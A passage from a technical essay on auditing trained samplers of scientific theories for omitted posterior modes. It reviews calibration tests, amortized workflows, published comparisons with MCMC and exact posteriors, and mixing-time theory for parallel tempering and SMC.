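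A generator that never proposes B, with or without the additional data, but is otherwise exact will still pass posterior SBC, because its output is the correct posterior for a prior that gives B zero probability. Säilynoja and colleagues consider such consistent errors very unlikely, but a missing mode could cause one. Engineers can avoid this weakness by drawing the initial theories from the reference sampler. If the reference finds B in the right proportion, a quarter of the initial theories will be B, and the likelihood ranks should reveal that the generator omits it.

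SBC is therefore a good first test of a generator, and it takes little compute. It doesn't guarantee correct results for any single dataset, as Talts and colleagues stress, or show that any of the theories describes reality.

### The Amortized Bayesian Workflow

Li, Vehtari and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Bayesian Workflow*, use MCMC only on datasets for which a trained network's output looks doubtful:

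1. The network produces 2,000 draws. A filter measures how far a summary of the dataset lies from the training data, and accepts the draws unless the distance is in the top 5% of those seen in training.
2. For the remaining datasets, the workflow weights each draw by its score divided by q, and accepts the result if the largest weights aren't too extreme.
3. If they are, it runs 2,048 short MCMC chains in parallel, starting from the network's draws.

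Li and colleagues tested this on four problems. The first two used simulated data, and the others used data from experiments on mice and from an online psychology test.

| Problem | Datasets | Accepted from network | Accepted after weighting | Accepted after MCMC | Never accepted | Minutes, against MCMC for all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extreme values | 1,000 | 523 | 357 | 87 | 33 | 15 against 85 |
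| Yes-or-no outcomes | 10,000 | 9,519 | 425 | 56 | 0 | 5 against 688 |
| Mouse perception | 8,526 | 7,213 | 1,215 | 69 | 29 | 37 against 2,217 |
| Human decisions | 15,000 | 13,498 | 827 | 554 | 121 | 659 against 11,594 |

The filter flagged about 5% of the yes-or-no datasets, as expected for data like those used in training. It flagged 48% of the extreme-value datasets, which Li and colleagues had simulated from a prior twice as wide as the one used in training.

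The workflow saves a lot of time, but it can't replace an audit for omissions. The filter examines the data, not the network's posterior, and Li and colleagues found that it accepted some poor results. If a generator never proposes B, the weights in step 2 would all be equal, so this step would accept its output. The chains in step 3 start from the network's draws and could stay near them. Li and colleagues trained their networks with an objective that favours covering every mode, which makes such omissions less likely but doesn't rule them out.

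An auditor could still use the filter to find promising instances and add a random sample of those it accepts. For high-stakes applications, Li and colleagues suggest sending every dataset to step 2 and, if necessary, to MCMC.

### Keeping the instances fresh

Engineers should choose the audit instances after they have fixed the generator's weights. If they choose earlier, the instances may end up in the training data or influence design decisions. The generator could then perform well on those instances and badly elsewhere.

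The audit instances should also look like ordinary cases. If they had a distinctive format or unusually clean measurements, training that rewarded good audit results could teach the network to treat audit datasets differently from others. A simple precaution is to store the generator's proposals for real queries and select the audit queries at random afterwards.

If engineers train the generator on the omissions they find, they can't use the same instances to estimate its failure rate afterward, because it may have learned to propose the missing theories only on those datasets. To rule out a failure rate of 1% with d = 0.5, they would need another 598 instances.

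They may need even more, because this training changes d. Suppose the audit finds half of all omissions with probability 0.9 and the other half with probability 0.1, so d averages 0.5. If training removes the first half, d falls to 0.1 and the next audit needs 2,995 instances. Engineers should therefore plant new omissions for every audit, including ones that earlier audits missed.

Repeated attempts also make it easier to pass by luck. A generator with a 5% chance of passing one audit has a 40% chance of passing at least one of ten, so engineers should report the failed audits too.

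### A sample budget

Li and colleagues' estimate for running MCMC on every dataset in the human-decision problem works out to about 46 seconds per dataset. At that rate, 598 instances would take less than eight hours. MCMC would take far longer with theories that are slower to score. The budget below assumes one second per score and 500,000 scores per SMC run, as in the earlier example.

| Part of the audit | Reference work | Machine-days |
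|---|---|---|
| 598 random real cases | One SMC run each | 3,461 |
| 50 high-stakes cases | Four SMC runs each | 1,157 |
| 20 causal-graph problems with five variables | Score all 29,281 graphs | 7 |
| 40 planted omissions | Reuse runs on the random cases | 0 |
| 1,197 simulated datasets | None, only q(T) for the generating theory | Negligible |

The total is about 4,600 machine-days, or four to five days on 1,000 machines. If each score took a hundredth of a second, the same audit would take 46 machine-days. In Xu's experiments on much smaller problems, the best SMC reference took between 70% and 282% as much computation as training the sampler under test.

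## What published comparisons have found

Researchers have compared trained samplers with MCMC, exact calculations or both, mostly to find out whether a new network was accurate on a benchmark. None of the studies below audited a system in use, and none sampled theories that were programs or scientific laws. They do show how far an engineer can trust a reference. Exact posteriors were available only for problems that were small or had a convenient mathematical structure. MCMC came very close to the exact posterior in two studies with continuous parameters, but it was far off on causal graphs, sometimes further off than the network.

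### Causal graphs with five variables

Deleu tested GFlowNets on causal graphs with five variables, where scoring all 29,281 graphs gives the exact posterior. Deleu trained a separate GFlowNet on each of 20 datasets of 100 simulated observations, in which every variable was a weighted sum of its causes plus noise. The GFlowNets' probabilities for simple features, such as an arrow from one variable to another, agreed closely with the exact ones.

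Deleu also compared the whole distributions. The measure was the Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD), which averages the KL divergences from each distribution to an equal mixture of the two. If J is the JSD in natural logarithms and each graph is its own group, the missing mass M satisfies

J / ln 2 ≤ M ≤ √(2J)

The table gives the average JSD for five ways of training the network. On-policy training uses only the construction routes the network generates, while off-policy training uses more exploratory ones. The reverse KL methods minimise KL(q, p) directly.

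| Training method | 3 variables | 4 variables | 5 variables |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed balance, off-policy | 0.000005 | 0.00002 | 0.0005 |
| Trajectory balance, off-policy | 0.0000004 | 0.000009 | 0.0005 |
| Trajectory balance, on-policy | 0.022 | 0.123 | 0.277 |
| Reverse KL, on-policy | 0.022 | 0.125 | 0.306 |
| Reverse KL, off-policy | 0.014 | 0.605 | 0.656 |

With five variables, the best two methods missed at most about 3% of the posterior. Trajectory balance missed at least 40% when the network learned only from its own routes. Both cases used the same loss function, so the difference came from exploration. Comparison with the exact reference revealed this difference. The JSD doesn't show how much of the 40% was support loss rather than misallocation.

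An untrained sampler also failed on graphs of the same size. In another experiment, Deleu had each method infer the strength of every causal effect along with the graph, and again calculated the exact posterior. The two MCMC methods were extensions of structure MCMC that differed in how they proposed new strengths.

| Method | Typical error in an arrow's probability | Correlation with exact probabilities |
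|---|---|---|
| Structure MCMC, graph and strengths proposed jointly | 0.357 | 0.07 |
| Structure MCMC, strengths proposed after the graph | 0.357 | 0.03 |
| DiBS | 0.312 | 0.74 |
| BCD Nets | 0.215 | 0.82 |
| GFlowNet | 0.018 | 0.998 |

The chains' arrow probabilities were almost unrelated to the correct ones, so an auditor who trusted either chain would have reported a nearly perfect generator as badly wrong. The auditor could have detected the chains' error by comparing scores. The strengths sampled by the jointly proposing chain had an average log density of −539 under the exact posterior, compared with about +5 for the GFlowNet's. Auditors therefore have good reason to compare the scores of individual theories before reporting a fault, instead of relying on how often each sampler visits them.

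### Larger causal graphs

There are about 10^72 causal graphs with 20 variables, too many to enumerate. At this size, Deleu compared the GFlowNet with two MCMC methods, DiBS, BCD Nets and two methods that fit a single graph to each of many resampled datasets. The GFlowNet was competitive on both measures used, which depend on the graph that generated the data. The expected structural Hamming distance (SHD) is the average number of changes to individual arrows that would turn a sampled graph into the generating one. The area under the ROC curve (AUROC) is the probability that a randomly chosen true arrow gets a higher probability than a randomly chosen absent one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

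Deleu criticises both measures because neither shows whether a sampler has found all the plausible graphs. A sampler that always returned the generating graph would have a perfect SHD of 0, even if it missed many other graphs that explain the data equally well. One that always returned a graph with no arrows would have an SHD of about 40 in this experiment, which Deleu considers reasonably good for a useless method.

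Karimi Mamaghan, Tigas and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges and Considerations in the Evaluation of Bayesian Causal Discovery*, examined how misleading such measures can be. They ran several approximate methods, including one based on GFlowNets, on graphs with five variables, for which they could calculate the exact posterior. When a dataset had only five observations, the exact posterior scored worse than some of its approximations.

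Karimi Mamaghan and colleagues then ranked the methods by each measure and by their MMD from the exact posterior. With five observations, the rankings from the graph-based measures had little or no correlation with the MMD rankings. With 100 observations they agreed much better, especially when the data could in principle identify a single graph. The researchers explain that small datasets leave many graphs plausible, while methods score better on the usual measures by being close to just one. A generator also has the most theories to leave out when the dataset is small. *SVI-DAG* (2026) still uses such measures, evaluating a new method by its expected SHD and AUROC, among other comparisons with a single true graph.

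The same weakness appeared with real data in Deleu's protein study, which used 853 measurements of 11 proteins in immune cells. Measured against the network that biologists had proposed, the graphs from structure MCMC and the GFlowNet had almost the same expected SHD (22.7 and 22.9) and AUROCs barely better than chance (0.51 and 0.54). The graphs' scores were more informative, because structure MCMC found a Markov equivalence class that scored higher than any among the GFlowNet's 1,000 draws. An auditor would then compare how often the GFlowNet proposes graphs from that class with how often it should.

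A larger version of the protein dataset had 5,400 measurements, many from experiments in which researchers had disturbed particular proteins. For these data, Eaton and Murphy had published the exact probability of each arrow in 2007, using dynamic programming, which did not produce the posterior over whole graphs. The exact probabilities had an AUROC of 0.816, compared with 0.700 for the GFlowNet and 0.665 for structure MCMC, which suggests that neither method closely approximated the posterior. With only the MCMC result, an engineer might have concluded that the GFlowNet was slightly better than the reference and needed no further checks.

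### Evolutionary trees

An evolutionary tree is a theory of how a group of species descended from common ancestors. *PhyloGFN* (2023) tests a GFlowNet that builds such trees by repeatedly joining two smaller ones, using eight standard datasets of 27 to 64 genetic sequences. It compares the results with those of MrBayes, an MCMC program that biologists treat as the gold standard. MrBayes estimated log Z by stepping-stone sampling, which runs chains at a series of powers of the likelihood, much as SMC moves its particles through stages.

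The table shows how far the estimates from two trained samplers fell below MrBayes's, in nats. A negative number means the trained sampler's estimate was higher. VBPI-GNN can generate only trees from a list its users prepare in advance, while PhyloGFN can generate any tree. The last column gives the correlation between PhyloGFN's log probabilities and the log scores for a set of probable trees. VBPI-GNN generated these trees, so they also tested PhyloGFN on theories it had not proposed itself.

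| Dataset | Standard deviation of MrBayes's estimate | PhyloGFN's shortfall | VBPI-GNN's shortfall | PhyloGFN's correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DS1 | 0.18 | 0.53 | −0.01 | 0.994 |
| DS2 | 0.48 | 1.33 | 0.16 | 0.930 |
| DS3 | 0.50 | 0.16 | −0.32 | 0.917 |
| DS4 | 0.54 | 1.77 | −0.12 | 0.942 |
| DS5 | 0.28 | 0.64 | 0.13 | 0.969 |
| DS6 | 0.86 | 6.61 | 0.30 | 0.993 |
| DS7 | 2.42 | 27.20 | −0.72 | 0.624 |
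| DS8 | 1.75 | 4.88 | 0.77 | 0.978 |

Something clearly went wrong on DS7, where PhyloGFN had both its largest shortfall and its lowest correlation. The shortfalls on the other datasets are hard to interpret because missed trees are not the only possible cause. PhyloGFN's estimate, from 1,000 samples, is too low on average even if it can propose every tree. PhyloGFN also rounded branch lengths to fixed intervals, which made its fit worse without removing any tree. The shortfall of 0.53 nats on DS1 would mean that PhyloGFN missed 41% of the posterior only if missed trees caused all of it.

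MrBayes's estimates were also too noisy for an audit. Missing a quarter of the posterior lowers log Z by 0.29 nats, and the estimates' standard deviation was larger than that on six of the eight datasets.

VBPI-GNN's estimate of log Z was within 0.8 nats of MrBayes's on every dataset, although VBPI-GNN could generate only the trees on its list. Those trees may hold nearly all the posterior probability, or MrBayes and the list may leave out the same trees, and comparing the two estimates cannot show which. A trained sampler's estimate far above MrBayes's could reveal that MrBayes had left out trees, because estimates like PhyloGFN's are too low on average. PhyloGFN's estimate was below MrBayes's on all eight datasets, and VBPI-GNN's was never above it by more than the noise.

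*PhyloGFN* also compares the trees themselves under a different criterion, parsimony, which favors the tree that requires the fewest mutations. Several trees can tie for best. PAUP*, a conventional search program that involves no training, and a version of PhyloGFN trained for parsimony found the same set of best trees on every dataset. The sets ranged from one tree on DS1 to 21 on DS8. PAUP* relies on heuristics, so both programs could have missed some of the best trees.

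### Continuous parameters

Baruah (2025), in *Amortized Inference of Multi-Modal Posteriors using Likelihood-Weighted Normalizing Flows*, compared trained networks with MCMC and a nearly exact calculation. A normalizing flow is a network that transforms draws from a simple distribution into draws from a complicated one. The problem was to infer four quantities from measurements of the decays of particles called B mesons. The measurements fit two values of an angle equally well, so the posterior has two separate modes. Baruah could calculate each mode's share almost exactly because the posterior splits into a pair of two-dimensional integrals.

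| Method | Share of the posterior in the larger mode |
|---|---|
| Exact calculation | 0.8111 |
| MCMC | 0.809 |
| Flows starting from one Gaussian | 0.824 ± 0.001 |
| Flows starting from two Gaussians | 0.819 ± 0.006 |
| One flow, corrected by importance sampling | 0.8100 ± 0.0011 |

All the methods found both modes. When each mode was treated as a group, the uncorrected flows had a missing mass of about 0.01. The flow figures are averages over five networks with different architectures, and the ± values show the spread among them. The networks that started from one Gaussian were all wrong by about 0.013, more than ten times their spread. They had learned from the same weighted sample, so they could share its errors.

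The MCMC reference did well partly because Baruah prepared it carefully. Baruah first ran nested sampling, another untrained method, to help determine how widely the chain should spread to cover both modes. Baruah also knew from the physics that there were two solutions. An auditor can do a similar preliminary run, but usually won't know how many modes to expect.

The rule for dividing the posterior into modes mattered as much as the flows' errors. The table splits the modes at the midpoint of one parameter. Splitting them by the angle instead changes the larger mode's exact share by 0.011, to 0.8220. If an auditor used one rule for the reference and the other for the generator, this difference would look like a fault in the generator even if the two distributions were identical.

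For the corrected result, Baruah drew 90% of the samples from the flow and 10% from the prior, then weighted them to match the posterior. Baruah notes that Dax and colleagues use the same kind of correction for networks that analyse gravitational waves. The prior draws guard against the flow missing part of the posterior, but in this problem 10,000 of them were equivalent to only about two draws from the posterior. The 20,000 in the final run were therefore equivalent to about four, which could give only a rough estimate of a mode that the flow had missed completely.

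Ko and Domke used much longer MCMC runs to evaluate a single network that handles many statistical models. For each of 144 simulated tasks, they ran four chains of the No-U-Turn Sampler (NUTS) and kept a million draws from each. NUTS uses the slope of the posterior to make long moves that are still likely to be accepted. To check the accuracy of these runs, they ran the same sampler on 30 more tasks whose posteriors were Gaussian and known exactly. Its error in the posterior mean averaged 0.00063. They also tested the network on 18 of those tasks, where its error was 0.047, about 75 times as large. Importance sampling reduced the network's error to 0.012.

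The references were therefore accurate enough to measure the network's errors. But a Gaussian has only one mode, so this check doesn't show whether the chains would find other modes where they exist. NUTS also requires continuous parameters because it uses gradients. Graphs and programs are discrete, so someone checking a generator of them has no gradient to use and can't expect the same accuracy from the same number of steps.

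Of these studies, Kucharský and Bürkner's is the closest to an audit, because they trained a network once and then compared it with MCMC on several real datasets. The data came from an experiment in which 11 people made hundreds of quick decisions. The model assumed that each person switched between guessing and responding carefully, and the network inferred how fast and how cautious the person was in each state. The network took about 40 seconds to process all 11 datasets, while MCMC in Stan took about 15 minutes.

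The network had passed simulation-based calibration on 1,000 simulated datasets. Kucharský and Bürkner then trained a classifier for each real dataset to distinguish the network's draws from Stan's. The best possible accuracy is (1 + M) / 2, where M is the missing mass, so the classifier's accuracy gives a minimum for M, apart from sampling error.

| Datasets | Classifier accuracy | Minimum missing mass |
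|---|---|---|
| Seven datasets | 0.55 to 0.65 | 0.10 to 0.30 |
| D | 0.71 | 0.42 |
| K | 0.82 | 0.64 |
| G | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| A | 0.99 | 0.98 |

On datasets A and G, the network's posterior barely overlapped with Stan's, and importance sampling could not correct the mismatch. On A, Stan's posterior lay in the tails of the prior, where the network would have had few training examples. The network put nearly all its draws in the wrong place, rather than missing one mode among several. If the 11 people were a random sample, two such failures would be consistent with a failure rate of about 2% to 52%.

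A test for data unlike the training data flagged A, G, K and one of the seven milder cases, but not D, where the network missed at least 42% of Stan's posterior. An audit that ran MCMC only on the flagged datasets would not have found this error.

Agreement was much better on two simpler problems with simulated data, where the classifier's accuracy was 0.53 and 0.56. Each problem had data from two or three groups, and Kucharský and Bürkner numbered the groups in order of their means. This prevented label switching, so neither the network nor Stan had to find the duplicate modes.

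Missing a large share of the posterior mass doesn't necessarily change every conclusion. On dataset A, the network's posterior for the parameters barely overlapped with Stan's, but both methods gave almost the same probability that the person was guessing on each trial. Guessing differed so much from the other state that even inaccurate parameters were enough to tell the two apart.

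## When probable theories lie far apart

The reference samplers in these comparisons did best when the posterior had a single mode or the researchers already knew where its modes were. An auditor usually has neither advantage. The theories a generator leaves out may be very different from the ones it proposes, and such theories are the hardest for a Markov chain to reach.

### How a bottleneck traps a chain

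In the six-theory example, the chain could jump from any theory to any other, so it reached B within about eight steps on average. Suppose instead that it can reach B only through a seventh theory, G, which fits the data badly and has a posterior probability of 0.000001.

The conductance of a group of theories S measures how easily a chain leaves it. For a chain that already follows the posterior,

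Φ(S) = (probability of being in S and leaving on the next step) / (probability of being in S)

B has a probability of 0.25. By detailed balance, the flow from B to G equals the flow from G to B, which cannot exceed G's probability. The conductance of B is therefore at most 0.000001 / 0.25 = 0.000004.

The mixing time is the number of steps a chain needs, from the worst starting point, to bring its total variation distance from the posterior down to 1/4. If S holds at most half of the posterior, the mixing time is at least 1 / (4Φ(S)), which for B is

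1 / (4 × 0.000004) = 62,500 steps

The University of Washington's lecture notes *Swendsen-Wang Dynamics and Lower Bounds on Mixing* give a short proof. If the chain's first theory is drawn from S in proportion to posterior probability, the chain's distribution starts at a distance of at least 1/2 from the posterior, because at least half of the posterior lies outside S. Each step changes the chain's distribution by at most Φ(S), so after fewer than 1 / (4Φ(S)) steps the distance is still above 1/4.

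An auditor's chain is more likely to start outside B. If it starts at a random draw from the rest of the posterior, it has at most about an 8% chance of visiting B in 62,500 steps. A 95% chance requires at least 712,500 steps, or more than eight days at one second per score. These figures assume the best case, in which the chain always moves from G to B. If G has 1,000 possible edits and only one leads to B, the minimum mixing time rises to 62.5 million steps.

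The wait grows exponentially with the number of parts of a theory that have to change together. For example, reversing one arrow in a causal graph might fit the data only if several neighbouring arrows reverse too. Suppose A and B differ in k parts, and each part that doesn't match the rest makes a theory 1,000 times less probable. A chain that changes one part at a time must pass through a theory that is half A and half B. A larger edit can redraw all k parts at once, but if each part has ten options, the probability of drawing them all correctly is 10^−k. The table gives the minimum mixing time in steps for each kind of edit, allowing for routes through all the half-and-half theories.

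| Parts that differ | One part per edit | All parts in one edit |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 78 | 25 |
| 4 | 26,000 | 2,500 |
| 6 | 7.8 million | 250,000 |
| 8 | 2.2 billion | 25 million |

The output of a trapped chain doesn't show that it is trapped. If the chain starts at A and never reaches B, it settles on the correct relative proportions for the five theories other than B. These are exactly the probabilities of the generator that never proposes B, so the estimated missing mass is zero, the same as for a perfect generator.

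### Missed modes in published tests

Nested sampling is another untrained way to estimate Z and sample from a posterior. It starts with many points drawn from the prior, then repeatedly discards the point with the lowest likelihood and adds a new one with a higher likelihood. Each replacement shrinks the remaining share of the prior by a roughly known factor. The estimate of Z is the sum of the discarded points' likelihoods, each multiplied by the share of the prior that the point accounts for.

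*Phantom-Conditioned Nested Sampling* (Albert, 2026) tested three nested sampling programs, each with 30 random seeds, on a ten-dimensional posterior with two modes. Each mode held half of the probability, but the narrow one had only 1/100,000 the volume of the wide one.

| Program | Likelihood evaluations per run | Average share given to the narrow mode | Typical error in that share |
|---|---|---|---|
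| JAXNS | 32 million | 0.298 | 0.396 |
| dynesty | 32 million | 0.017 | 0.483 |
| PolyChord | 41 million | 0.363 | 0.273 |

The narrow mode's correct share is 0.5, but many of the JAXNS runs gave it almost no weight, as did dynesty on average. Albert suggests that PolyChord did better because it identifies separate clusters of points early and tracks each cluster's volume.

The programs' own error estimates would not have alerted an auditor to their mistakes. JAXNS reported a standard deviation of about 0.049 for log Z, but its typical error was 0.75. Only three of its 30 runs had a 95% interval that contained the true value. Albert used the intermediate points from each run to refine the estimates. This cut the reported standard deviation to 0.014, but the typical error was still 0.74, and none of the 30 intervals contained the true value.

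SMC had similar trouble in Xu's hardest test. The target had 16 dimensions and 32 modes, which Xu rotated and stretched so that simple moves would work badly. With 70% of the computation used to train the sampler under test, a tuned SMC reference had an average error of 0.287 in the missing mass. With 282%, the error was still 0.111, almost half of B's share in the six-theory example. On two simpler targets, the best SMC settings had errors of 0.015 and 0.008.

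Xu's own method searches directly for modes. It starts from many random points, climbs from each to a nearby peak, and estimates the probability around the peak from its height and curvature. On the hardest target, 256 starts gave an error of 0.0008 with 2.7% of the training computation. To check whether the search is complete, Xu compares the modes found by all the starts with those found by a quarter of them. This check can fail too. In one case, both sets of starts found the same four of eight modes, so the search looked complete although its estimate was off by 0.29.

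The search also failed on a more realistic problem, a cluster of 13 atoms known as LJ-13. The atoms attract each other at a distance, repel each other up close, and have about 1,500 stable arrangements. Xu ran five searches of 6,000 starts each. All five found the lowest-energy arrangement, but none found more than 446 arrangements.

At low temperatures this didn't matter, because the lowest-energy arrangement held all the probability. At high temperatures, several arrangements shared it, and the first 500 starts accounted for only 3% to 4% of the probability that all 6,000 found. A mode can hold a lot of probability even if few starts lead to it, although Xu had expected the most probable arrangements to be easy to find. At every temperature where the cluster had several important modes, the search failed to find them reliably.

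Xu's method also needs slopes and curvature, which causal graphs and programs don't have. An auditor could still search by accepting only edits that raise the score. This might find an omitted theory, but it wouldn't show how much probability lies around it.

### Parallel tempering

Parallel tempering, which Yang and Piantadosi used for programs, needs only the score. It runs several chains at once, each with the likelihood raised to a different power λ, as in the stages of SMC. Bottlenecks are easier to cross at low powers. If A and G have the same prior, G is 400,000 times less probable than A at λ = 1, but only 25 times less probable at λ = 0.25. A chain at λ = 0.25 can therefore pass through G to B far more often than a chain at λ = 1.

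At regular intervals, the sampler proposes to swap the theories of two neighbouring chains. If the chain at power λ is at T and the chain at a lower power λ′ is at T′, it accepts the swap with probability

min(1, [P(D | T′) / P(D | T)]^(λ − λ′))

The priors and normalising constants cancel in the acceptance probability. The sampler always accepts a swap that moves a better-fitting theory to the higher power. If T is at power 1, T′ is at power 0.5, and T′ makes the data 100 times less likely than T does, the sampler accepts the swap with probability 0.1. Swaps leave every chain's target distribution unchanged, so the chain at full power still samples from the posterior. A series of swaps can bring B from a low power to full power, so the full-power chain can reach B without passing through G.

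Xu tested parallel tempering with 16 chains on a version of the 32-mode target without the rotation and stretching. The sampler under test missed 98.54% of the probability. Parallel tempering estimated this share at 97.32% after 1,000 steps and reached the correct figure after 3,000. The 3,000-step run took 15.7 times as much computation as the direct search, which was almost as accurate.

### When tempering is fast and when it is slow

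A sampler mixes rapidly if the number of steps it needs grows only polynomially with the size of the problem, and torpidly if the number grows exponentially. Woodard, Schmidler and Huber (2009), in *Conditions for rapid mixing of parallel and simulated tempering on multimodal distributions*, prove that parallel tempering mixes rapidly if four conditions hold:

1. At every power, a chain confined to one mode explores it quickly.
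2. The chain at the lowest power moves quickly among the modes.
3. Neighbouring powers give similar enough distributions for swaps to succeed reasonably often.
4. No mode loses too much of its probability as the power falls.

They raise the whole score, including the prior, to a power, so their swap rule uses scores instead of likelihoods. If the modes are mirror images, the fourth condition holds automatically.

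One of their examples, the mean-field Ising model, is discrete. It describes magnets that each point up or down and tend to align. When the tendency is strong enough, the model has one mode with most magnets up and another with most down. If a chain flips one magnet at a time, the time it takes to cross between the modes grows exponentially with the number of magnets. Parallel tempering takes only polynomial time if the number of powers also grows with the number of magnets. An earlier thesis, *Conditions for Rapid and Torpid Mixing of Parallel and Simulated Tempering* (Woodard, 2007), shows that a fixed set of powers can be too small.

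The theorem describes how the required time grows, but it doesn't tell an auditor when to stop. It gives a lower bound on the spectral gap, a number that controls how fast a chain converges. The distance from the target shrinks by a factor of about 2.7 every 1/gap steps, apart from an initial constant. With J modes and N + 1 powers, the bound is

gap ≥ [γ^(J+3) × δ² / (2^12 × (N + 1)^4 × J³)] × g_between × g_within

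Here γ measures the fourth condition, δ measures the third, and the last two factors measure the second and first. Even if all four equaled 1, their best possible value, the bound for two modes and 11 powers would still allow 1/gap to be as large as 480 million steps. The sampler might be far faster than that, but the theorem wouldn't be enough to prove it.

*Sufficient Conditions for Torpid Mixing of Parallel and Simulated Tempering* (Woodard, Schmidler and Huber, 2009) shows what goes wrong when the fourth condition fails. It defines a mode's persistence at a given power as the mode's probability at that power divided by its probability at full power, capped at 1. In the SMC example, B holds 0.1% of the probability at power 0, 1.8% at power 0.5 and 25% at power 1, so its persistence is 0.4% at power 0 and 7% at power 0.5.

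Low persistence creates a trap that no choice of powers can avoid. Near full power, B holds plenty of probability but the chain can't cross to it. At low powers the chain can cross, but it rarely visits B because B holds so little probability there. Woodard and colleagues prove that, whatever the number and spacing of the powers,

gap ≤ 12 × the largest value, over all powers, of persistence × conductance

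so tempering is slow if at least one of the two is tiny at every power. This happens when a posterior has a very narrow mode and a very wide one with similar probabilities, as in Albert's test. At half power, Albert's narrow mode would hold only about 0.3% of the probability.

A long, precise theory can behave like a narrow mode. Under a prior that favours brevity, a theory 40 bits longer than a rival is equally probable only if it makes the data about a trillion times as likely. If the sampler raises only the likelihood to the power 1/2, the longer theory becomes about a million times less probable than the rival. Raising the whole score, prior times likelihood, to that power keeps the two theories equally probable, but it also raises the total probability of the vast number of poor theories, and the chain can spend nearly all its time on those.

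Engineers often judge parallel tempering by whether the lowest-power chain moves freely and neighbouring chains swap often. Woodard and colleagues warn that a sampler can pass both checks even when persistence is low.

Tempering can also be slow on discrete spaces. In the mean-field Potts model with three or more colours, each site has a colour and tends to match the others. Tempering takes more than polynomial time to mix on this model, whatever temperatures are used. *Simulated Tempering and Swapping on Mean-Field Models* (2015) also examines simulated tempering, in which a single chain changes its power as it runs. In some cases this is slower than an ordinary chain by more than a polynomial factor, because the chain spends time at powers where crossing is even harder.

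More recent proofs cover more kinds of posterior. *Rapid convergence of tempering chains to multimodal Gibbs measures* (Son, 2026) studies continuous distributions with several wells and doesn't require the user to know where the wells are. At low temperatures, which correspond to high powers, an ordinary chain takes exponentially longer as the temperature falls, while Son's bound for parallel tempering grows only as the 11th power of one over the final temperature. Halving that temperature can still multiply the guaranteed time by about 2,000. The constants also depend on the number of dimensions and the height of the barriers. Most importantly, every well must keep a substantial share of the probability at all the temperatures used, which excludes modes with low persistence.

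### Dispersed starts and published theories

A chain that starts in B's mode doesn't have to cross a bottleneck to reach it, so engineers can start many chains from widely separated theories.

The difficulty is choosing starting points that have a reasonable chance of leading to B. Most theories drawn from a prior that favours brevity are short, so few chains start near a long theory. Engineers can generate longer ones, but random long theories usually fit the data badly, and the chains may then drift towards whichever mode is easiest to reach. LJ-13 shows that the easiest modes to reach need not be the most probable.

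Comparing the chains shows whether they explored different regions, but not whether they explored them all. A standard statistic, R-hat, compares the variation between chains with the variation within them and is close to 1 when the chains agree. *The MCMC convergence graph* (Gu, Lakatos and Hamis, 2026) calculates R-hat for each pair of chains and draws a line between any two with a value below a threshold such as 1.05. Chains in the same connected group have probably explored the same mode. In one example, eight chains correctly revealed a target's two equally probable modes but split into groups of five and three, so the sizes of the groups don't measure the modes' probabilities. The paper also points out that a single connected group could mean that the chains explored every mode or that they all stayed in the same one. If each chain has a 10% chance of starting in B's mode and cannot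 cross into it later, all eight chains miss it 43% of the time and can still agree perfectly with each other.

Chains can also start from published theories. An engineer translates each theory into the generator's language and computes its score, which may already reveal that the generator missed a probable theory. Even if the published version fits badly, the chain can edit it into a better one nearby. This brings human knowledge into the audit without training the sampler.

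An audit that starts from published theories can't find theories that differ greatly from anything people have written, and a poor translation can make a good theory look improbable. It also conflicts with Bengio's proposal to train the generator on every published theory, because the audit would then mainly test whether the training worked. Engineers could reserve some published theories for the audit, but then the generator couldn't learn from them.

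### Slower annealing

In SMC, engineers can add stages between the prior and the posterior, or add moves at each stage. With more stages, the weights change less at each one, so the particles in a mode are less likely to die out before they improve. Extra moves give particles more time to cross between modes while the power is low.

Newer theory explains why SMC can succeed where a single chain fails. *Convergence Bounds for Sequential Monte Carlo on Multimodal Distributions using Soft Decomposition* (2024) proves error bounds that depend on how quickly the moves explore each mode, not on how quickly they cross between modes. If the population already has particles in every important mode, resampling can adjust their numbers as the power rises, and no particle has to cross between modes at full power. The proof needs somewhat stronger assumptions than similar results for simulated tempering.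 *On the complexity of standard and waste-free SMC samplers* (Le Fay, Chopin and Vihola, 2026) gives bounds for a finite number of particles, both for averages over the posterior and for Z, and uses them to work out how the required computation grows with the number of stages and dimensions.

Slower annealing doesn't help much if a mode becomes important only when the particles can no longer reach it, as in Neal's two-peak test. In Xu's hardest test, four times as much computation cut the SMC error by about 60%, but the error was still large. For a mode with very low persistence, engineers may need an enormous number of particles to start with even one in it.

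A trained proposal could make longer jumps than any of these methods, but it might have learned to avoid the same theories as the generator does.

### Why no finite run can rule out an omission

Xu proves that no method of this kind can certify that a sampler has found everything. For any algorithm that evaluates a continuous target and its derivatives at finitely many points and to finite precision, there are two targets that give identical readings but differ by almost 1 in the sampler's missing mass. Xu constructs the second target by adding a peak to the first, far from every point the algorithm evaluated. The peak can hold nearly all of the probability and still change the readings by less than the algorithm can detect.

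Suppose an engineer has scored a billion discrete theories, and their scores add up to 100. If one more theory has a score of 9,900, it holds 99% of the posterior. The billion scores would be the same whether or not that theory existed, so the engineer can't rule it out without knowing something about the theories that nobody has scored.

The prior provides one such piece of knowledge. Let R be the total prior probability of all the theories that the engineer hasn't scored, and L_max the highest likelihood that any theory could have. The scores of those theories can't add up to more than R × L_max. If the known scores add up to Z_known, then

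unscored share of the posterior ≤ R × L_max / (Z_known + R × L_max)

In the SMC example, suppose the engineer has scored every theory except B. The known scores add up to 75, R is 0.001, and B's likelihood is 25,000. If the engineer knew that no theory could have a likelihood above 25,000, the bound would be 25 / (75 + 25) = 25%, which is B's share. If the engineer knew only that likelihoods could not exceed a million, the bound would be 93%.

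The bound is useful when the data are too weak to distinguish strongly between theories. If the scored theories hold 99% of the prior, and no theory can fit the data more than ten times as well as they do on average, the unscored theories hold at most about 9% of the posterior.

With more data, the bound usually becomes useless. Suppose there are 1,000 yes-or-no observations, and the best theory found so far takes 100 bits to state and gives each actual outcome a probability of 0.9. Its likelihood is about 10^−46 and its prior about 10^−30, so its score is about 10^−76. A theory could predict every outcome with certainty, so L_max is 1. If the best theory found accounts for nearly all of Z_known, the engineer would have to score theories that hold all but about 10^−78 of the prior to bring the bound down to 1%. The bound is loose because it treats every unscored theory as fitting the data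 perfectly, though nearly all would fit badly.

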